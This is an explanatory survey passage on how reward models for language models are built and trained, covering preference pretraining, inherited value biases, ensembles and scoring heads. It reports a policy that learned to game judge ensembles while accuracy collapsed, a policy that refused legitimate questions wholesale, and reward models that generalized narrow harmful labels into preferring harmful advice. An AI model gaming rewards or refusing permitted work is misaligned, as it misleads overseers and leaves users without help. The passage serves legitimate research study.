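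A likely reason is that an edited caption differs from the original in one clear respect, such as a color or a number, that the backbone already represents well. The better response in an ordinary preference pair may differ in many ways, and there may be no fixed weighting of the existing features that captures them. The comparison is not perfectly even, since the longer captions gave the probe more than twice as much text. Each result also comes from a single run.

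Full fine-tuning matched the probe on Multimodal RewardBench only at 8 billion parameters and above. It still trailed the probe on VL-RewardBench at 32 billion, although Li and colleagues stopped that run at step 150 of 400. Training the probe took about a thousandth of the compute of full fine-tuning. Scoring takes about the same compute with either method, because each response still has to pass through the backbone.

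A probe also has little protection against misleading features. In a benchmark category covering safety and bias, the probe scored 99.8% with the 2-billion-parameter model and 18.7% with the 8-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues traced this to response length. The smaller model's probe tended to score longer responses lower, and the larger model's did the opposite, despite the same training recipe.

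A probe is therefore a reasonable choice when the quality being judged is narrow and the backbone already detects it. For ordinary preference pairs, these results favor retraining the backbone. However, they all come from vision-language models, and the better choice could be different for text-only models.

### Preference pretraining

Preference pretraining trains a reward model on cheap comparisons from the web, such as two answers to the same question with different numbers of votes, before training it on the final preference data. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* tested whether this reduces the number of expensive labels the model needs.

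Anthropic collected comparisons from Reddit, from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. A preference pretraining dataset typically held millions of pairs, compared with thousands or tens of thousands for the final stage.

The obvious way to use a pair is to train the model to score the better text, A, above the worse text, B. The paper calls this ranked pretraining. Anthropic got better results by converting each pair into two new comparisons:

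- Text A with the label GOOD should score higher than text A with the label BAD.
- Text B with the label BAD should score higher than text B with the label GOOD.

Each new comparison has the same text on both sides, so the model learns whether a label suits a text and never compares A with B directly. The paper calls this binary pretraining, which doubles the number of comparisons.

Anthropic then fine-tuned the models on smaller datasets of summaries, common-sense completions and ethical judgements. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, preference pretraining significantly improved accuracy for models above roughly 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less.

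Binary pretraining beat ranked pretraining by an average of 5 percentage points with 500 final pairs and 2 points with 5,000, although the results varied a lot between datasets. Anthropic had not expected this, because a preference model is meant to learn a ranking. Its explanation is that ranked pretraining teaches the model a detailed ordering of forum posts, which the model has to unlearn when the final task calls for a different order, while binary pretraining leaves the scores less rigid. An experiment with synthetic data appeared to confirm this explanation.

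Anthropic also tried replacing the worse text in each Reddit pair with one written by a language model. This improved results on common-sense completions and, to a lesser extent, on summaries. Both datasets contain machine-written text, including all the wrong answers in the common-sense test, so the model may partly have learned to recognize machine writing. Results were mixed on ethical judgements, where none of the text was machine-written.

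Li and colleagues trained a probe to prefer human captions to a model's captions for the same images. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. When it was used to choose among a model's captions, the ones it picked mentioned more objects that weren't in the image than randomly chosen captions did. The probe had learned to tell a person's writing from a model's, which doesn't help when a model wrote both responses.

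Anthropic's own *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) was the first large project to use preference pretraining. The 2021 experiments had not shown how much the benefit would grow with more forum data and larger models.

### Scaling up with forum votes

*WorldPM*, a 2025 paper from the Qwen team and its collaborators, began by comparing data sources, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 preference pairs from each. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. A model trained only on the mathematics section of Stack Exchange scored 83.3, so the subject of the posts seems to matter less than the quality of the voting.

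The team then built all 15 million training pairs from Stack Exchange. For each question, it sampled two answers and labeled the one with the higher net vote as preferred. WorldPM cites Anthropic's finding in favor of binary pretraining and calls its own method binary. But its method section describes training directly on the higher-voted and lower-voted answers, which is ranked pretraining in the Anthropic paper's terms. The two papers appear to mean different things by "binary", and WorldPM does not test the GOOD and BAD conversion at this scale.

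More training helped with some kinds of judgement but not others. On tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as fluent answers that contain an error or miss the question, the loss fell with more data for models of every size. It followed a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced the loss by about the same proportion.

On tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, the results depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of these tests. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones as training continued. The 72-billion model improved on all of them.

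More data did not help at any model size on tests of subjective preference. These tests used choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare chatbots), ratings by trained annotators, and judgements by GPT-4. The Qwen team suspects that style is part of the problem, since many raters like long, heavily formatted answers.

WorldPM also relied on length at first. Early in training, it correctly ordered 82% of forum pairs in which people preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The 57% gradually rose, while the 82% stayed about the same. As the model stopped depending on length, it agreed less with raters whose judgments still depended on it.

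This explanation covers only part of the result. After the team adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on the two human-labelled tests, but more training data still did not improve performance. The paper does not establish why. Forum voters may reward different qualities from those people want in a chatbot's reply.

The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, just as its gradients spiked. WorldPM interprets this as a shift to a more general way of representing preferences, though that is hard to judge from one training run.

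The team next fine-tuned models on three existing preference datasets, starting either from WorldPM or from a model that had not gone through the forum stage. The table shows how many percentage points the forum stage added, averaged over eight tests with checkable answers.

| Final preference dataset | Number of comparisons | Gain, 7-billion model | Gain, 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | About 7,000 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
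| UltraFeedback | About 100,000 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| RLHFlow | About 800,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Training on forum pairs first helps less as the final dataset grows, as in Anthropic's experiments, although these datasets also differ in quality and content. With 800,000 final comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model gained less than one point from 15 million forum pairs. The forum stage added 0.6 to 1.9 points on human choices from Chatbot Arena and had mixed effects on the larger model's safety test results.

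This pattern is also relevant to choosing a checkpoint. Ahrabian and colleagues measured large differences between starting models after training on HelpSteer2, the dataset where WorldPM found its largest average gains from a better starting point. The 14% that Ahrabian and colleagues reported may therefore be near the upper end of what a developer with more data could expect.

WorldPM tested whether its reward models produced better policies. The Qwen team trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on internal data, one with the forum stage and one without, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. On the team's own tests, the forum stage raised the policy's score by 7.9 points in coding, 5.0 in following instructions and 4.6 in creative writing. The gains were smaller in mathematics (2.3) and open questions (1.1). On public benchmarks, the score rose by about 2 points on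 Arena Hard and hardly improved on two others, where scores were already high.

This is more useful evidence than benchmark accuracy alone, but other researchers cannot check the internal data or tests. WorldPM also points out a limit to scaling. The model improved most clearly in mathematics and code, where developers need a reward model least because they can often check answers with a program. More forum data did not help with subjective qualities, where developers need one most. The paper concludes that progress there depends more on better annotation and ways of modelling preferences than on larger pretraining datasets.

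### Comparing policies instead of preferences

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* replaces forum votes with records of which language model wrote each response, which are even easier to collect. Its method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognize when two responses come from the same policy.

The argument for this begins with the formula that gives the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β. Solving it for the reward gives

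r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt,

where π* is the ideal policy and π_ref is the starting one. A reward function therefore describes how the ideal policy differs from the starting policy. POLAR's developers conclude that a model able to measure differences between policies would be a good basis for any reward model, whatever people happen to prefer.

The formula does not fully justify the method. It compares the probabilities that two specific policies assign to one response, whereas POLAR learns to judge whether two responses seem to come from the same source. The two are related, but only experiments can show whether one is a good substitute for the other.

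To create training data, the developers gave prompts to a large and varied pool of language models. Each example has two responses from one model, A₁ and A₂, and a third from a different model, B. The reward model reads two responses at a time and scores how well they match. The loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B)),

so training pushes the score up for responses from the same model and down for responses from different ones. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but no one has to say which response is better.

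At this point the reward model can detect similarity but not quality, so the next stage trains it on human judgements. People rank three responses to a prompt, and the best one becomes the reference. The reward model then learns to score the second-best response as a closer match to the reference than the worst.

The two stages partly conflict, because all three ranked responses come from the same policy and the first stage would have taught the model to treat them as equally good matches. The POLAR paper argues that the human ranking makes the responses function as if they came from different policies, some closer to human standards than others.

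The reported results are strong. The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR raised accuracy over leading reward models from 54.8% to 81.0% on science and technical questions and from 57.9% to 85.5% on creative writing. On average, it beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by 5.8 points. Training with POLAR also raised policies' average scores on 20 benchmarks, from 47.4% to 56.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 64.5% to 70.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. Performance followed a power law in compute, with a correlation close to 0.99.

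However, some of POLAR's advantage may come from the reference response it receives rather than from pretraining. The reference can contain the correct answer or show what a good story looks like, while a standard reward model such as WorldPM receives only the prompt and the response it has to score. A fair comparison would give the same reference to a reward model of the same size that had skipped the first stage.

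POLAR's target changes with the reference, so it has no fixed author to favor and avoids the problem that Li and colleagues found when they trained a probe to prefer human writing. But its scores can be only as good as the references, and a valid answer could score poorly because it takes a different approach from the reference. Training a policy with POLAR also requires a good response to every training prompt, written by a person or a strong model, which an ordinary reward model does not need.

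## What a reward model inherits from its starting weights

A pretrained backbone gives a reward model its knowledge of language, but it also brings preferences that no annotator expressed. One developer trained two reward models, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama, on the same preference data. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama model scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

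*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. Such a pattern would give developers a reason to consider starting from random weights, even though starting from pretrained weights requires far fewer labels.

### Scoring every possible word

A scalar reward model doesn't generate text, so researchers can't ask it which responses it would score highly. Instead, they can use exhaustive token search, which takes a prompt with a one-word answer and scores every token in the model's vocabulary as the response. This produces a complete ranking without sampling. In an earlier study of ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

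Christian and colleagues described these differences in terms of values, using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills". Another covers communion, relationships with other people, with words such as "love" and "friends".

The researchers applied the lists to ten leading models from RewardBench, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. The 54 prompts were rewordings of two questions, half asking for the best thing ever and half for the worst. They scored only the nouns on the lists, which took much less compute than scoring whole vocabularies, and compared the median rank of each group of words.

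When the prompt was for the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt was for the worst thing. The differences were about two-fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

The reversal matters because a model that gave "love" a high score in any context would also rank it highly as the worst thing. Christian and colleagues tried a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, and the results were less clear. Under both kinds of prompt, Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama models did, while Llama models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did. Those differences may have more to do with which words a model scores highly in general than with its values.

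The bias is also relative, in that a Llama model and a Gemma model both scored more communion words than agency words highly, but by different margins. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama model, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma model.

Comparing these ten models isn't enough to show that the backbone is responsible, because they also differ in size and training method. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion.

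### Tracing the preference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the language models themselves. They measured how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer with each of 82 nouns that are single tokens in both models' vocabularies. Both the chat versions and the versions with only pretraining had the same split between agency and communion as the reward models, so chat training did not create it.

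They then searched the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share for the largest differences. Comparing log-probabilities directly gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever write, so they scored each token as

½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If Gemma gives a word a 10% chance and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.35. If the chances are one in a billion and one in a million, the ratio is much larger but the score is only about 0.000003.

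For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so a larger backbone from the same family seems unlikely to remove it.

### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

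To isolate the effect of the backbone, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, keeping the data, the Bradley-Terry loss and all other settings the same. They trained low-rank adapters for two passes through the data and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps.

With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the first saved copy, narrowed over the next three, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. By then, the two models had moved toward each other. The Gemma model ranked "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower than it had at first, while the Llama model ranked "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

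The researchers also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data had little effect, but the amount mattered. They conclude that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons, though they plot the remaining gap without stating its size.

Two further results suggest that 100,000 is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more than the Gemma one, and its distance from the Llama model did not shrink at all over 106,000 comparisons of training on Skywork. Llama and Gemma reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed strikingly. However, that team's method deliberately preserves the backbone's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

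Adapters may also have made the bias more persistent, since they restrict how far the backbone can change. Christian and colleagues did not compare adapters with full fine-tuning. They also did not train any policies, so the effect on a finished chatbot is inferred from the scores.

The change is probably slow because ordinary preference data contains little about whether love is greater than freedom. Annotators mostly compare longer answers to practical requests. Many scoring functions fit those labels about equally well, and the backbone influences which one training finds. "Bias" is a slightly awkward word for the result, because humans have no agreed ranking of love and freedom from which either model departs. The problem is that the choice of backbone determines the model's ranking without anyone intending it to.

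### How a narrow lesson spreads

Pretrained features also affect how far a reward model generalizes from its labels. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* tested this with deliberately bad data. It built on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a language model on one narrow kind of harmful example can make it misbehave in unrelated situations.

The experiment used two reward models, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen3-8B, that their developers had already trained on 26 million comparisons. The researchers fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs of either medical or financial advice in which the harmful response was labeled "chosen". In one pair, a person with credit card debt starts a job where the employer matches retirement contributions. The "chosen" response uses faulty arithmetic to recommend giving up the match until the debt is paid off.

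A different language model wrote the 799 test pairs, which covered eight kinds of advice, including law, careers, relationships and home safety. Before fine-tuning, both reward models scored the sound response higher in every pair. After training on medical advice alone, the Llama reward model scored the harmful response higher in 97% of legal pairs, 83% of financial pairs and 55% of relationship pairs.

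The researchers also trained the underlying language models on the same 1,000 pairs, using either DPO on the full pairs or SFT on the harmful responses. A language model has no score to compare, so they counted it as preferring whichever response had the higher average log-probability per token. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model favored the harmful response.

| Model | Before training | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
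|---|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 0 | 87.6 | 97.6 |
| Llama language model, DPO | 24.8 | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| Llama language model, SFT | 24.8 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen reward model | 0 | 91.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen language model, DPO | 22.5 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| Qwen language model, SFT | 22.5 | 46.3 | 47.4 |

(The paper also gives 95.5% for the Llama reward model after financial training, but its results for the eight kinds of advice average 97.6%.)

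The reward models changed much more, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Fine-tuning trains a reward model to produce exactly the score the test measures, while a language model's probabilities also reflect how natural a response sounds.

As a control, the researchers trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the more polite one was labeled "chosen". This also changed the backbone a great deal. In the original Llama reward model, the last-token features for a sound response and a harmful one were about 28 degrees apart. Both kinds of training reduced the angle to about 4 degrees and shrank the gap between scores. But the politeness model still scored the sound response higher in 90.5% of pairs. Only the harmful labels reversed the order, by moving the features of harmful responses slightly closer to the direction that the head scores highly.

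The head turned by less than half a degree, so nearly all of the change took place in the backbone. This fits a simple explanation of why the model generalized beyond medicine. Pretraining probably gives a model some features for harmful advice that it uses across medicine, money and law. Training could fit the 1,000 labels by rewarding either only harmful medical advice or harmful advice in general, and the general rule may require a smaller change to the weights. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* cites evidence for this from language models, where the general solution reached a lower loss for weight changes of the same size, but it did not test the explanation directly in reward models.

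The lesson carried over only partly to broader questions, such as what to do when bored or which historical figures to invite to dinner. On these, the Llama reward model favored the harmful response in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about 5 points, so a developer who relied on that benchmark could easily miss the problem. Most of the results come from single runs, both original reward models come from the same lab, and nobody trained a policy with the altered versions.

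Pretraining is useful because the model shares features across subjects, which is also why a bad lesson spreads. A few thousand good labels can teach a pretrained reward model about subjects the labels never mention. A network with random weights would probably spread both good and bad lessons less.

### Different pretraining runs make different errors

Even two pretrained models with the same architecture and the same source of training text can produce reward models with different preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5, an older language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models per size for each task.

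On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models had similar accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when choosing the best of 64 new summaries, two models from the same pretraining run picked the same one 43% of the time, and two from different runs did so only 26% of the time. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore did not detect a difference that would affect which responses a policy learned to produce.

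An ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models, can cancel some of these differences. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning seed. The table shows how often a larger reward model trained on the same preference data scored the selected response higher than one from the starting policy.

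| Task | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

When a separate language model was the judge, ensembles with different pretraining seeds again did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on assistant replies. With reinforcement learning, the results also depended on reward model size. With 770-million-parameter reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the resulting summaries averaged 1.43 for a single model, 1.56 for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 2.04 for one with different pretraining seeds, as scored by the larger reward model. With 3-billion-parameter models, both ensembles reached about 2.36, compared with 1.73 for a single model.

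Neither kind of ensemble removed the errors that its members had in common. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with ensembles from different pretraining runs, they found several:

- The share of assistant replies written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
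- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

### Would random weights remove the bias?

Starting from random weights would remove anything specific to Llama, Gemma or Qwen, but not preferences that come from the labels. Annotators in Eisenstein's summary data slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, and policy training greatly exaggerated both. A reward model trained from scratch on the same labels could learn the same preferences, perhaps more strongly, because length is much easier to detect than quality for a network that hasn't yet learned language.

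The source of the lists is less certain. They were about as common among rejected replies as among preferred ones, so the labels did not obviously favor them. They may have come from pretraining, since all five runs drew their samples from the same collection of web text. They may also have come from some other quality that annotators liked and that lists often have. An ensemble of reward models trained from scratch could help separate these explanations.

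Random starting weights also influence a reward model's scores. If the labels don't determine whether "love" should score above "freedom", the scores from a network trained from scratch will depend partly on its random start. Errors of this kind differ from one random start to another, so they tend to cancel when a developer averages several networks. A preference inherited from a shared backbone appears in every copy, so averaging doesn't remove it.

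The amount of data needed to train from random weights further weakens the case for using them. In experiments by Christian and colleagues, about 100,000 comparisons removed much of the difference between Llama and Gemma. That is almost certainly too few to teach a network to read. A developer with enough comparisons to train a text reward model from scratch could probably also weaken many inherited preferences in a pretrained one, although the Qwen result shows that this might not always work.

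It may also be possible to correct a bias without discarding the backbone. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a method that identifies which attributes of a response, such as length or a confident tone, influence a reward model's scores, then adjusts the head to reduce their effect. One version raised average scores across five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks. The method deals with superficial attributes, though. A preference for freedom over love is harder to correct because someone would first have to decide the right balance.

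### Mixing base models

A developer could instead build reward models on several public language models and average their scores. This takes the developer much less compute than Eisenstein's approach, since other companies have already done the pretraining, but several networks still have to score every response.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out how much averaging can help. Suppose J reward models make errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the ensemble's error is then

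σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

With five models and uncorrelated errors, the variance falls to a fifth of its original value. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.6 of the original, equivalent to using about 1.7 independent models. Adding more models at that correlation cannot bring it below half the original.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more optimistic result, proving that an ensemble of reward models approaches the true reward as more models are added. But the proof assumes that the models are independent approximations of that reward, which is false if they all share a bias.

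Developers also can't find a shared error by checking whether the models agree. If every model gives long answers two extra points, their scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases, so developers need an outside measure of quality.

This especially limits ensembles that save compute by having their members share most of their weights, because the members then also share most of what those weights contribute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several ensembles of this kind, including a single backbone with multiple heads and ensembles of low-rank adapters.

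A mixture's neutrality depends on which models the developer includes. Llama and Gemma lean in opposite directions on agency and communion, so averaging them might produce something more balanced, but adding Qwen would tip the average back toward communion. Models with more widely spread scores also have more influence on the average.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried mixing model families during policy training. They used language models as judges, without training them on preferences, and asked them whether the policy's solution to a math problem was correct. The more likely the judges were to answer "Yes", the higher the policy's reward. The ensemble averaged across judges from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families.

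The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the answer was wrong. One of the judges was the policy itself, which may have made this easier. Trained reward models might behave differently.

Giving the judge some correct answers worked better. In a run with a single judge, Rentschler and Roberts included the right answer in 1% of the judge's prompts, and this prevented most of the collapse. Such answers are easy to obtain for math problems, but developers would need people to provide the outside check for the kinds of judgement where inherited values matter most.

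## Scalar scores and implicit rewards

Two reward models with the same backbone and training data can rank responses differently because they may turn the backbone's features into a score in different ways. Most designs add a small head that outputs one number, several numbers or a distribution. DPO adds no head and computes the score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text. Both approaches score a response without first generating a written judgement.

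### One number per response

The standard scalar head turns the features at a response's last token into one score. That score can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry loss and as the reward in any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

However, a developer can't tell from a low score whether the response is false, rude or dangerous. The score also doesn't show whether labelers disagreed, and it is reliable only once the response is complete. Each of the other heads is designed to fix one of these problems.

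### Several ratings combined by weights

A multi-attribute head gives a response a separate score for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It learns from ratings of those qualities instead of preferences. If s_k is the rating for attribute k and r_k is the head's output, the loss for one response is

loss = (1/|M|) · Σ (r_k(x, y) − s_k)², summed over the attributes in M,

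where M is the set of attributes that someone rated for that response and |M| is their number. Skipping the unrated ones lets a developer combine datasets that cover different qualities. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, describe the training set of ArmoRM, a reward model of this kind built on Llama 3. It has 569,000 examples and 19 attributes, and each example has ratings for only some of them.

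Squared error ties the scores to a fixed scale. Adding 5 to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, but it would raise the squared error of a perfect fit from 0 to 25.

Policy training still needs a single number, which is usually a weighted sum of the attribute scores. Suppose each attribute is scored from −2 to 2. A detailed but risky answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, while a well-explained refusal scores 0 and 2. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the answer totals 1.1 and the refusal 0.6. With the weights swapped, the refusal ranks higher, with 1.4 to the answer's −0.1. The right weights depend on what the user asked, so ArmoRM uses a small extra network, called a gate, to set them.

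This kind of head can score only the qualities on its list. If nobody rated responses for originality, the model has no score for it. Bad weights can also make the overall score wrong even when the individual ratings are accurate.

### Three heads tested in policy training

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, compared three ways to produce a combined score for a model that answers questions about images. GPT-4o rated responses for helpfulness and harmlessness and chose the weights to suit each query. The researchers then trained three reward models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 7,853 preference pairs and 13,802 rated responses:

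- The single head predicts only the weighted score.
- The sequential model first learns to predict the two ratings. The researchers then freeze it and train a small network to turn its two predictions into a final score.
- The parallel model predicts both ratings and the weighted score, and all three outputs train the backbone together.

The parallel model's loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss on the weighted score with squared error on all three outputs. The single head uses both kinds of loss on its one output.

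Wen and colleagues used each reward model to train a policy with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. In the table, static accuracy is measured on pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2. The win rates come from the BeaverTails-V benchmark, where 50% means the trained policy is no better than the original model. The last column gives the share of MM-SafetyBench attacks that drew a harmful response.

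| Reward model | Static accuracy | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Single head | 79.1% | 13.9% | 29.1% | 37.3% |
| Sequential heads | 85.5% | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.5% |
| Parallel heads | 96.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 31.7% |

The policy trained with the single head learned to give stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate questions. Attacks succeeded less often because the policy refused so much, but it was nearly useless as an assistant.

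The sequential model predicted the separate ratings well, with accuracies of 92.6% for helpfulness and 87.9% for harmlessness. Its weakness is probably the final network, which receives only the two predicted ratings and so can't change their weights to suit the query. Given the risky answer and the refusal from the example above, it would have to rank the same one higher every time.

The comparison favors the parallel model in some ways. The parallel model's results are identical to those of the complete Pragma-VL system, which gave the policy extra training in recognizing visual risks before GRPO. Wen and colleagues do not say whether the other two policies had that training. The extra training can't account for the whole difference, because in a separate test without it, GRPO reached win rates of 58.5% for helpfulness and 65.1% for harmlessness, apparently with the parallel reward model.

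The single head was also never trained on the separate ratings, so the experiment tests the value of extra labels as much as the shape of the head. GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged the results, which could favor the model that fits GPT-4o's ratings most closely.

*Pragma-VL* offers a proof that parallel heads always make smaller errors, but the proof has a gap. It shows that reducing the squared error reduces an upper bound on the preference error, which doesn't guarantee that the preference error itself is smaller.

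Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with a single scalar head, so a single head does not always fail as it did here. It may perform worse when it is trained on only a few thousand pairs and the balance between two goals changes from one prompt to the next.

### Heads that output a distribution

If half of a response's raters give it 0 out of 4 and the other half give it 4, a scalar head trained on the ratings will learn to output about 2, a score that nobody gave. A distributional head is designed to represent the spread of ratings.

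The simplest kind outputs a mean and a variance, which define a bell curve. The variance shows that raters disagree, but the curve has only one peak, so the two camps still appear as a wide spread around 2. Another kind predicts quantiles, such as the scores below which 10%, 50% and 90% of ratings should fall. Its predictions can contradict one another, for example by putting the 50% mark above the 90% mark.

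Wang and colleagues instead use diffusion, a method best known from image generators. To train the head, they take a known rating r₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

r_t = √a · r₀ + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the rating survives. A small network receives the mixture, the noise level and the backbone's features for the response. It learns to predict the noise, with squared error as the loss.

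To score a new response, the head starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps, which produces one possible set of ratings. It repeats this 32 times from different noise. If similar responses had both high and low ratings in training, some of the sets should have high ratings and others low ones. The frozen backbone processes the response only once, so the repetition takes little compute.

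Wang and colleagues averaged the samples into one score and tested the model on five benchmarks, one of which has two scores. They describe ArmoRM and the quantile model QRM as having the same training data and backbone. The table also includes FsfairX, the scalar reward model whose backbone they reused. The last column is recalculated from their results.

| Reward model | Type of head | Average of six scores | RMB | Average without RMB |
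|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Multi-attribute | 62.3 | 64.6 | 61.9 |
| QRM | Quantiles | 64.1 | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| FsfairX | Scalar | 64.3 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| Diffusion model | Diffusion | 66.2 | 78.0 | 63.9 |

The diffusion head has the highest average, but QRM is slightly ahead when the RMB benchmark is excluded. The two also may not share a backbone, because the diffusion model uses Llama 3 and QRM's name indicates Llama 3.1. FsfairX, which has an ordinary scalar head on the same backbone as the diffusion model, came within two points of it, though it was trained on different data. URM, which predicts a mean and a variance, averaged 66.1.

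Averaging 32 samples per response, instead of using one, raised the diffusion model's score on RewardBench 2 from 56.5% to 65.6%. ArmoRM scored 66.5% without any sampling.

The distributions do contain some information about disagreement. In a dataset where several people rated each response from 0 to 4, helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of responses. The diffusion head's samples formed separate clusters for 55.5% of those responses, but also for 37.6% of the responses whose ratings were within one point of each other, so clusters are a weak sign that people disagree about a particular response.

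A developer can use the spread to set aside uncertain cases. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of RMB's helpfulness pairs with the most overlap between the two distributions, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. When the model had to choose a response every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average improved results by less than 0.4 points in every test. A scalar model provides a similar signal, since a small gap between two scores also suggests an uncertain choice.

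In policy training, the diffusion head did slightly better than the two alternatives Wang and colleagues tried. Starting from the same SFT model, the policy trained with the diffusion head scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 for the one trained with FsfairX and 71.5 for the one trained with ArmoRM. They did not train a policy with QRM. Policy training used only the average of the diffusion head's samples, so this result doesn't show that information about disagreement helps.

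### A score for each token

An ordinary scalar head can score a response at any token, but training uses only the score at the last token. The earlier scores are close to noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, cut pairs of responses off halfway and found that standard reward models preferred the better response only 48% to 60% of the time.

Nikulkov's method trains the score at each token to predict the final score:

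r(x, y up to token k) = the expected value of r(x, y), given x and y up to token k.

Suppose half of the answers with the same opening end with a score of 2 and the other half with −1. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 0.5, so training with squared error teaches the head to predict the expected score.

For each response in a pair, the method adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

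0.01 · Σ (r_k − r_final)² + 0.1 · Σ (r_k − r_(k+1))²,

where r_k is the score at token k. The first term pulls every score toward the final one, and the second pulls it toward the score at the next token. In both terms, training treats the later score as fixed, so an early guess can't drag the final judgement toward it.

These terms closely match the two standard ways of training a value function, the network PPO uses to predict how much reward an unfinished response will earn. The method needs no new labels or layers.

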